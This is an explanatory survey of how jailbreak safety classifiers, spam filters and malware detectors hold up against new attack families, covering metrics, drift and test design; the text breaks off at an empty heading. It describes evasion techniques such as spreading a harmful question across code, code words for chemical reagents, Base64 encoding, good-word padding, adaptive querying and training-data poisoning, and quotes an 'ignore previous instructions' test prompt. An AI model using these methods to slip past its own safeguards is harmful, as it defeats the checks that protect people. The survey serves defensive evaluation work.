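# How safety classifiers trained on known jailbreaks perform against new kinds of attack

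## Safety classifiers, attack families and how detection is measured

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless, so that an AI system can block the harmful ones. Developers add these classifiers to large language models because people have found many ways to get the models to answer requests they were trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. A prompt or conversation designed to do this is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it worth sharing and reusing.

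Most safety classifiers learn from known jailbreaks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. Spam filters and antivirus programs faced the same problem decades earlier. It is easy to mismeasure how much protection remains when a new kind of attack appears, and how fast that protection declines. "New" can mean several things, and the usual summary figures can look excellent even when a classifier misses one kind of attack almost entirely.

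### What a classifier reads and how it learns

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these defences, sorts them by whether they act before the model receives the prompt, during its computation, or after it has answered. A prompt classifier can stop an attack before the model processes it, but its only input is the request. A response classifier examines what the model wrote.

Classifiers that read only the prompt or only the response can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safeguards of the AI developer Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, so that no single piece of the prompt looked suspicious. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which made the response look innocent on its own. Anthropic's remedy was an exchange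 classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt and checks it in batches while the model is still writing. Reading the prompt makes it much easier to recognize that the flavourings stand for reagents.

These classifiers all learn from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier to give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned for this job. An activation probe is far smaller, usually a linear function, and reads the internal activations that the protected model already computes. Before labelling begins, someone must decide what counts as harm. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced an early guard model from Meta, calls for a list of risks to serve as the classifier's categories and guidelines that separate harmful from harmless content in each category.

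The label usually covers the whole example without marking which words made it harmful, and this matters a good deal for jailbreaks.

### Exploit and payload

A jailbreak prompt consists of an exploit *e* joined to a payload *p*, written *e* ‖ *p* in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The exploit is the part that defeats the safeguard, such as a story in which the model plays a character without rules. The payload is the harmful request inside it. Since every training example labeled "harmful" contains both parts, a classifier can fit its training data by recognizing either the exploit or the payload.

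Some products are explicitly designed to detect either harmful content or attack techniques. Llama Guard's categories are harms. Prompt Guard, a smaller Meta classifier, has categories that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) defines by technique, and the documentation of Meta's *PromptGuard 2* describes training on patterns and phrases common in jailbreak attempts. In a usage example for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a prompt tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and then asks for help with a blank placeholder where the unsafe action would go. The prompt gets the maximum score of 1.000 for its form alone, since it requests nothing harmful.

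A classifier that has learned to recognize the form of known jailbreaks should cope well when one carries an unfamiliar harmful request, but badly when a familiar request comes in a new kind of jailbreak. A classifier that has learned to recognize harmful content should cope better with familiar requests in new jailbreaks, unless encoding or metaphor hides the content, but it may miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. The first classifier will tend to wrongly flag innocent role-play, and the second will tend to wrongly flag a toxicologist's questions.

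Some evidence suggests that defences recognise the jailbreak, and some that they recognise the harmful request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight language models on harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in jailbreaks. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks. One explanation is that those models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, though errors by the automated graders or a failure to understand the altered prompts could produce the same result. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides evidence that a defence can recognise harm. It trained a defence that rescales selected attention heads inside the model, using only plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, nearly the same as the 96.58% it rejected after training on plain requests and two jailbreak families.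 However, it also refused about a tenth of the prompts in a test of over-refusal, which would be too many for most deployed products.

### Families and variants

An attack family is a set of attacks that share a method, such as role-play, encoding or optimized suffixes (strings of characters that a search algorithm finds and appends to the request). A variant changes an attack but keeps its family's method. Researchers disagree about how many families there are. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists seven, while the taxonomy behind the MLCommons benchmark has four, divided into seventeen mechanisms. Variants are far more numerous. The research organization FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calculates that these combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks.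 No training set will hold them all, so a classifier has to generalize even within known families.

When attackers combine methods, it is hard to tell a variant of one attack from a member of another family. For example, a well-known role-play script that a classifier reliably catches could be rewritten in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. The result could be classed as a variant of the role-play attack or as a member of another family. Giarrusso and colleagues put role-play and encoding in different families, and their annotation can record both at once. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out the MLCommons scheme, which allows each prompt exactly one category. The later benchmark chooses that category by the dominant mechanism, which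 avoids counting a prompt twice but still requires someone to decide which mechanism dominates.

When evaluating a classifier, it is useful to group attacks by the part that gets them through. If the classifier flags a script in plain text but passes the encoded version, the encoding gets the attack through, and the attack belongs with the encodings. Whether the attack is new depends on the training data. It is an unfamiliar combination of familiar methods if the classifier was trained on other encoded attacks, but it belongs to a new family if the training data contained no encoded text, even if the script is old. A detection rate on "unseen" attacks therefore means little without a description of the training set.

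### Drift, new families and adaptive attackers

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs a classifier receives. As users find new uses for a chatbot and jailbreak scripts acquire new wording, the training data become less representative of the traffic. In the notation of Piet and colleagues, the distribution of prompts *p(x)* changes over time, while *p(y|x)*, the correct label for any given prompt, stays the same. When drift is slow, defenders can have the classifier label the newest prompts and then retrain it on them, because its labels are still mostly right.

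If a new family of attacks has none of the signals that the classifier relies on, the classifier will label those attacks harmless, and retraining on its own labels will reinforce the mistake. Piet and colleagues found this self-labelling effective against the gradual change in their data, but warn that it fails against wholly novel attacks.

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the particular defence it faces. This can be done without a new family, for example by rewording an old role-play script until the classifier lets it pass. Timm and colleagues call a method dynamic if it queries the target repeatedly and alters the attack according to the results, and static if it uses a fixed sequence of prompts, even over several turns. A classifier might generalize well to new families and still be beaten by an attacker who keeps adapting a known one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin,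 2026) therefore treats adaptive attack and distribution shift as separate problems that need separate tests. Many published detection rates, including those of Piet and colleagues, assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. These rates are best read as optimistic for any system that determined people will attack.

### Thresholds, rates and rare attacks

A classifier typically gives each input a score, and the system blocks inputs that score above a threshold set by the developer. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

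Developers commonly start from the false positives they can afford. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold for a budget α as

τ = Q₁₋α{ s(x) : x ∈ C },

where *s(x)* is the score of prompt *x*, *C* is a set of harmless prompts and Q₁₋α is the quantile that a share α of those scores exceeds. The choice of *C* turns out to matter. When they set a 5% budget on tidy, curated instructions, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was reading.

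False positive budgets have to be small because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. A false positive rate of 0.1% yields 0.001 × 999,900, or about 1,000, false alarms a day. Even if the classifier catches every attack, only one alarm in eleven is genuine. For half of them to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. Security researchers call neglecting this arithmetic the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it persists. The same arithmetic is why *JailbreaksOverTime* gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and why Anthropic's team set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

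Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones no service could use. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector with an AUC of 0.918 on one family of suffix attacks caught only 0.2% of them when limited to a 5% false positive rate. If every attack scores higher than about 92% of harmless prompts, the AUC is about 0.92, but a 5% false positive rate puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless scores, just above all the attacks. On another language model, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the same family from 11.4% to 100%.

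Averaging over attacks is similarly misleading. Suppose that 95 of every 100 attacks are familiar and the classifier catches 99% of those, while 5 are new and it catches 10% of them. The overall detection rate is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 10% = 94.55%, even though nine in ten of the new attacks get through. If the new method spreads until it makes up half of all attacks, the overall rate falls to 54.5% with no change in the classifier. An attacker who knows about the new method faces the 10% detection rate even before it spreads. Detection rates by family are therefore much more informative than any pooled rate.

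The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful response. It measures the whole system, and it is usually lower than the classifier's miss rate because the model may still refuse or give a useless answer when the classifier misses an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore report the two rates separately.

Comparing success rates across papers is treacherous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published contest in which one method had a single try per request and its rival counted as successful if any of 392 tries worked. A request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They also show what an imperfect judge does to the result. If α is now the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

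TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own true and false positive rates. When Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels, the best had a false positive rate of 5.8% on one of the two datasets. Give such a judge a true positive rate of 90% and a system that attackers really defeat 1% of the time, and the measured success rate comes out at about 6.6%. The stronger the defence, the more of its apparent failures are the judge's errors.

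### Four ways to test for generalization

The simplest test is a random split, in which researchers shuffle all the examples, train on most and test on the rest. This shows whether the classifier has learned its training distribution but very little about how it handles new attacks, because the training set contains near-copies of the test examples. A subtler flaw is that researchers often pool datasets, some containing only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier can score well by recognizing which dataset an example came from. Fomin worked with 18 such datasets and found that one probe's AUC dropped from 0.996 to 0.912 on datasets wholly excluded from training.

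A split by time trains on earlier examples and tests on later ones. This comes closest to a deployed classifier's situation because new attacks appear in their real order and proportions. Using this split, Piet and colleagues found that a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. But the later data mix old attacks with new ones, so, as with the 94.55% figure, overall performance can fall only slightly even if the classifier misses every attack from a new family. The result is also limited to attacks from the test period. If nobody invented a radically different attack in those months, the test doesn't measure how well the classifier would have detected one.

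Holding out a whole family isolates the effect of novelty much better, and researchers can repeat the test for each family. But if held-out role-play attacks, for example, share phrases or payloads with attacks that remain in training, the test is easier than it looks. Holding out a dataset keeps that collection's quirks out of training, but the remaining datasets may contain the same family. Both methods test only attacks that researchers already know. Benchmarks built from known techniques have the same limit, and Timm and colleagues say that passing theirs does not guarantee a secure model, although failing it is strong evidence that a model is insecure.

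Only live attacks by people test how well a classifier withstands attackers who adapt to it. In the trials that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants tried to build one jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the marks of an answer from an unprotected model, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Results are reported as vulnerabilities per thousand queries or as the hours needed to find one. They can't be converted into a detection rate because there is no fixed set of attacks, and they depend on who took part, for how long and for what reward. For one of Anthropic's systems, participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight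 questions in close to as much detail as the unprotected model, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

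## Spam filters, 1998 to the present

Spam filters were among the first classifiers to face people who rewrote their material to get past them. In 1998 Mehran Sahami and colleagues applied a statistical method called naive Bayes to email, and many filters soon adopted it. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows why it caught so much spam and how a spammer could defeat it.

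### Scoring a message by its words

A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. It treats the words as independent of one another within each class (hence "naive"), so the evidence from them simply adds up. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the score as

log [ P(spam) / P(legit) ] + Σᵢ log [ P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit) ],

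where each Xᵢ is a feature of the message, such as a word it contains. A word that is more common in spam has a positive weight, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail has a negative one.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero, and the filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 9 to 1, or about 2.2 in natural logarithms. The frequencies below are invented, and the example counts only words that appear in the message.

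| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 4% | 0.1% | 40 | +3.7 |
| click | 20% | 5% | 4 | +1.4 |
| free | 30% | 10% | 3 | +1.1 |
| attached | 4% | 12% | 1/3 | −1.1 |
| meeting | 2% | 10% | 1/5 | −1.6 |
| Thursday | 1% | 6% | 1/6 | −1.8 |

A message with the first three words scores 6.2, or odds of 480 to 1, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words at the bottom, the score drops to 1.7, or odds of about 5 to 1, and the message gets through. The recipient can still read the offer to refinance a mortgage. In jailbreak terms, the innocent words are the exploit that gets this payload past the filter.

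### The contest as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, put this contest into mathematics. The filter is a function *C* that assigns a class to each message, and the spammer has a function *A* that turns a spam message *x* into a disguised version *A(x)*. Legitimate mail stays as it is. The spammer chooses *A* to maximize

U_A = Σ P(x, y) [ u_A( C(A(x)), y ) − W(x, A(x)) ],

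where *y* is the true class, *u_A* is what the spammer gains from the filter's verdict and *W* is the cost of the disguise. The filter's designer maximizes a matching sum, with penalties for missed spam and much larger penalties for blocked legitimate mail. The spammer is an adaptive attacker, since the best *A* depends on *C*.

A spammer facing a naive Bayes filter does best to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's score below the threshold, as long as those changes cost less than a delivered message is worth. A designer who anticipates this can improve the filter. For each incoming message *x′*, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x′*, and uses the total in place of the ordinary probability that a spam message would be *x′*.

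Dalvi and colleagues compared ordinary naive Bayes with an improved filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164.

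The recovery is impressive, but the improved filter was built with information about which kind of change the spammer would make and what it would cost, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Later work on adversarial training likewise depends on which attacks the designer chooses to simulate. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The filter began to treat the innocent words that spammers used most as suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and the filter then treated them as innocent again.

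### What good words did to a trained filter

Lowd and Meek studied an attacker with less knowledge, and trained two filters on a larger dataset of 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used a maximum entropy model, which also has weights and a threshold but fits the weights directly to the labels. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though some of those errors came from users' mistaken labels.

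An attacker who could not query the filter had to guess which words it associated with legitimate email. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because spammers had already used so many of them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Adding 112 of them to each message got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and the maximum entropy filter took 149.

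The attack was far more efficient when the attacker could query the filter. The attacker changes a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter just barely classifies it as spam. Adding any single good word then gets it past the filter, so the attacker can test every word in a dictionary this way. With about 4,300 queries, the attacker could get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter by adding 20 words, and with about 69,000 queries, by adding 9. Before the attack, this filter had missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat with queries.

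In a further test, spammers could add up to 100 words per message from lists found in this way. Naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 additional messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and gave these messages extra weight. After retraining, the amount of spam each filter blocked was within 1.4% of the amount before the attack.

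This is strong evidence that retraining works against an attack the defender has collected, but weaker evidence about the next attack. The retest apparently drew on the same word lists, and an attacker could query the retrained filter to find new words. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that their case for retraining assumes defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### How quickly filters aged

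Real spammers changed their methods constantly, but not all at once. Calton Pu and Steve Webb (2006) tracked the techniques that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, detects with individual tests. According to *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008), 236 of Pu and Webb's 495 techniques died out during the study, 64 persisted at a steady level and 195 fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and found that a similar share died out (51%, against 48% in the earlier study). However, they had to devise their own definitions of the three patterns, and far more techniques counted as persistent in their data (31% against 13%).

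*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Rules introduced in a release generally matched less and less spam after its release date. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Spammers' reactions to the filter probably explain part of this decline, but some would occur even without them, because developers write rules for the spam they currently see. However, one technique, putting illegal characters in the subject line, rose from 1% to 5% of spam after SpamAssassin began to detect it.

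The average combines kinds of spam with very different detection rates. Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The largest group, 41% of the total, was "classical" spam that even the 2002 release caught more than half the time. Another 36% was a kind that became common around 2004. The releases from 2002 to 2004 caught at most 7% of it, the 2005 release caught 22%, and the 2007 release caught nearly all of it. So content rules missed most of a common kind of spam for about three years. These figures exclude blacklists of known senders, so a complete installation would have done better.

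Results were less severe for filters that learn from a user's own mail. In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) used two collections of 10,000 emails, each covering about a year. They trained filters on the first 1,000 emails and tested them on the rest in order of arrival. Updating helped, but how much depended heavily on the method. A filter that added its own mistakes to its stored examples every day and reselected its features every month had average error rates of 5.6% and 6.1% on the two collections. A filter that replaced its training set each month with 1,000 recent messages had error rates of 13.4% and 13.9%. Discarding old examples may increase errors because old spam keeps arriving. Guerra and colleagues found several generations of spam in every year they examined.

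Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) report the most reassuring results in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*. They filtered one month of a person's mail using progressively older training data and measured error as 1 − AUC, so lower is better. In one mailbox, the error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training data aged by about ten months. In another, it rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% after six or seven months, a much larger relative increase but still a small error.

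Much of this stability came from the message headers, which record how an email was sent. With the body text alone, the error in the first mailbox rose from 0.02% to 0.1%. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept changing their text while the networks that delivered it changed little. They also found that updating only one class can cause errors. When they combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter learned to recognize recent messages by their dates and server names, and flagged recent legitimate mail as spam.

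These slow declines are compatible with the collapse in Lowd and Meek's experiment. The spammers writing to those two mailboxes were trying to beat filters in general, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker could query the target filter and choose words to get past it.

### Image spam, a family with no text to score

In 2006 spammers began to put their whole sales pitch into an image. *The game goes on* (2006), a talk at that year's Virus Bulletin conference, describes messages whose entire content was in randomized image attachments, and Kaspersky, the security company, identified graphical techniques as the distinguishing feature of that year's spam. Such a message has no words to add to the sum in the naive Bayes formula, so if half of all mail is spam, its text score is zero, well below the threshold of 2.2 in the example above. Because the pixels were randomized, a filter also could not simply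 look for exact copies of a known image.

Retraining on words could do little against image spam, which required new features. New labels had been enough to repair the weights after the good-word attack because that attack left traces in features the filter already measured. Optical character recognition (OCR) could extract the text from a picture and pass it to the ordinary filter. According to eWeek's *The Spammers Strike Back*, OCR works well on black letters against a white background, but specks, colour changes and wavy letters easily confuse it while leaving the message readable to people. Headers were another source of features, since a spammer who hides the text still has to send the message from somewhere.

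Image spam rose and fell quickly. According to Symantec's monthly spam reports, it made up about half of all spam in January 2007 and less than a tenth by that July. By then spammers were also trying PDF attachments, another way to hide text from filters.

### Disguised letters and rewritten messages

Spammers have also long disguised individual words, as in "vi@gra", so that filters do not recognize them. Google's RETVec (2023), which converts text into numbers for a classifier, gives a misspelled or disguised word nearly the same numbers as the original. Google reported that replacing Gmail's previous converter with RETVec raised spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The method covers many kinds of character tricks, including spellings that nobody has used yet, but it does not help when a spammer chooses different words.

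Language models can reword spam cheaply. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Malte Josten and Torben Weis had GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, rewrite spam and ran the results through SpamAssassin. Up to 73.7% of the rewritten messages passed as legitimate, compared with at most 0.4% for a simpler attack that used dictionary-based word replacement. The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. It works like the synonym attack of Dalvi and colleagues, but the language model chooses much better replacement words.

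### Why mail filtering stayed usable

Email providers get a constant supply of labels because recipients can see the spam that gets through and many report it. In early filter competitions, the standard test gave the filter the correct label immediately after every message. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes this test and a more realistic one, added in 2006, with delayed labels. Developers of jailbreak classifiers don't have this supply of labels, because the person who receives the harmful answer is the attacker, who has no reason to report it. They have to find successful jailbreaks through their own testing, bounties or other classifiers.

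Sender reputation gave spam filters a second advantage, and it forced spammers to work on more than their wording. In *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a Microsoft spam fighter names two major changes since 2004: the growth of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and spammers' use of Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail to exploit those services' good reputations. An AI company can also track accounts and ban repeat offenders, but it has less information when an attacker opens a new account, and none when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

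Spam filters and jailbreak classifiers can both be retrained frequently, and developers of jailbreak classifiers have begun to do this quickly. Retraining is risky if attackers can influence the training data. Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, and the retrained filter then blocks ordinary mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier experiment that also increased false positives.

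A spam filter can also be useful even if it misses some spam. Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through, since one more unwanted advertisement does little harm. Spammers need to reach huge numbers of people to make money, so a filter that stops most spam is largely effective. A safety classifier that blocks most jailbreaks can still fail, because someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon needs only one that works.

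## Malware and intrusion detectors, 1998 to the present

Malware detectors classify programs, and intrusion detectors classify activity on a network or computer. As with spam, attackers keep changing their methods. A missed attack does far more harm than a missed spam message, though, because one intruder or one ransomware file can shut down an organization. Researchers in this field also began early to measure detection of familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately.

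### Old and new attacks in the DARPA evaluations

In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a blind test of intrusion detectors, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes a test network that imitated the traffic of a small Air Force base, with software simulating secretaries, programmers and managers. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks for training, then ran their systems on two weeks of unlabelled traffic that included kinds of attack absent from the training data. In all, the laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types.

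*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, summarizes the 1998 detection rates of the best systems. At ten false alarms a day, these systems detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks, but their detection rates for new attacks depended heavily on the attack category.

| Category | What the attacker does | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
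| Probe | Scans a network for weaknesses | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| User-to-root | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's | Above 60% | Above 60% |
| Denial of service | Overloads or crashes a service | About 80% | Below 25% |
| Remote-to-local | Gains access to a machine from outside | About 80% | Below 25% |

The loss in the last two categories is smaller but still large in the original paper on the 1998 test, where the best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks.

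New probes and user-to-root attacks probably had more in common with old ones. Any probing tool has to contact many machines, and any user-to-root attack gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers, so a detector that looks for those effects doesn't need to recognize the tool. The new remote attacks left fewer such signs. In one, software on the victim's machine visited a web server once a day, and the attacker hid commands in what looked like normal replies. Stolfo and Lee (1999), who entered a system from Columbia University, reported far fewer false alarms than with existing products, but conceded that none of the systems had adequately detected numerous new attacks.

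The 1999 evaluation concentrated on this weakness. It used 58 attack types, and the training data included only a few of the new ones. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn normal traffic patterns. The systems again detected new attacks poorly, and ten of the 58 types were missed completely by every system.

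Lippmann and colleagues attributed the misses to signatures for old attacks that did not match new ones, systems that did not analyse the network protocol an attack used, and machines that kept no audit records. Retraining can fix only the first. The other two resemble image spam, where the filter's input did not contain the evidence. The size of the gap between old and new attacks also depends on which new attacks the laboratory chose to write.

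### From signatures to learned detectors

A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that identifies a known piece of malware. Signatures cause few false alarms, but malware authors can defeat them by compressing or encrypting the program so that its bytes change. Antivirus companies therefore also use machine learning and heuristics, which are looser rules about suspicious properties.

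Learned detectors often use static features, which software can extract from a file without running it. For a Windows program, these include its size, its text strings, the libraries it uses and how random its bytes look. DREBIN, a well-known research detector for Android, checks an app for more than two million features, such as requesting a particular permission or calling a particular function. It then adds up learned weights for the features it finds, as a spam filter does for words. It has a similar weakness if a few features have most of the weight and attackers stop using them. Static features can also fail altogether. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an experiment in which obfuscated code defeated both virus scanners and a static detector.

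Antivirus companies update their products constantly, which makes it hard to tell how well a product handles malware that its makers have never seen. Retrospective tests therefore withhold updates. The testing organization AV-Comparatives stopped updating products on a set date and ran them on malware that appeared afterwards. Virus Bulletin compared each product's detection rate on malware from the three weeks before the product was submitted with its rate on malware from the week after. These tests measure how much detection declines over days or weeks, mostly on malware from families that the companies already know.

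### How test design inflated the scores

By the 2010s, researchers were publishing near-perfect results for learned malware detectors, with F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1, the usual measure, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the detection rate). *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the detectors.

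Researchers often failed to account for when samples appeared. Many used cross-validation, which randomly divides the data into parts and tests on each part after training on the others, so nearly every malware family in the test data also appears in the training data. Others collected their malicious and harmless apps from different years. A detector can then score well by recognizing an app's age, for instance from the version of Android's programming interface it uses.

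The other problem was the proportion of malware in the data. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, which gives a precision of 64% and an F1 of 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89. MaMaDroid, another Android detector, had a published F1 of 0.99 on data that were 86% malware. Estimates of the real share range from about 6% to 19%.

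Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, and the share of malware in the test must be realistic. They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, training on the 2014 apps and testing on those from the next two years. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, which removed some of the hardest cases, so even the corrected scores may be somewhat optimistic.

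| Detector | F1, cross-validation | F1, in order of time | Average precision over two years | Average recall over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 |

Both columns of F1 scores use 10% malware, so the scores fell only because of time. Most alarms were still correct, but DREBIN missed about half of the malware and MaMaDroid missed about four-fifths. An operator who looked only at the alarms would have seen little sign of the missed malware.

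To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time,

AUT(f, N) = [1 / (N − 1)] Σₖ [ f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ) ] / 2,

where *f(xₖ)* is the score in period *k*, *N* is the number of periods and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. A detector with a perfect score in every period has an AUT of 1. If the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the AUT is 1.9 / 3, or 0.63. A detector that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 through the same four values would also get 0.63. The AUT is thus a fair way to rank detectors over a period, but the separate monthly scores are needed to see how quickly one decays.

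### Four years without retraining

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps and lengthening the test to four years. They again trained only on apps from 2014, and compared DREBIN with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table gives the AUT of F1 for selected three-month periods.

| Months after training | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
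|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 13–15 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

DREBIN's score held steady for nine months and then fell by a third within half a year. Both detectors partly recovered late in the fourth year and then collapsed, so a single decay rate would describe their performance poorly. Since nobody had retrained them, the recovery must have come from a change in the apps, perhaps the return of malware resembling the 2014 training data.

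The longer test also overturned the two-year study's finding that the neural network, with an AUT of 0.64, was the detector most resistant to decay. The network's AUT was slightly higher than DREBIN's in the test's first two years (0.64 against 0.61) and slightly lower in the last two (0.36 against 0.39).

Detectors can decay faster than this, or much more slowly. Alharbi and Syed cite a 2023 study by Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner, in which an Android detector trained on a year of data fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs, where a detector trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. Some of its loss came at the start of 2018, when the dataset's creators deliberately included harder malware. A detector for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, but over only ten weeks. Kan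 and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, which gives malware authors less reason to change their code.

### New families and changes within old ones

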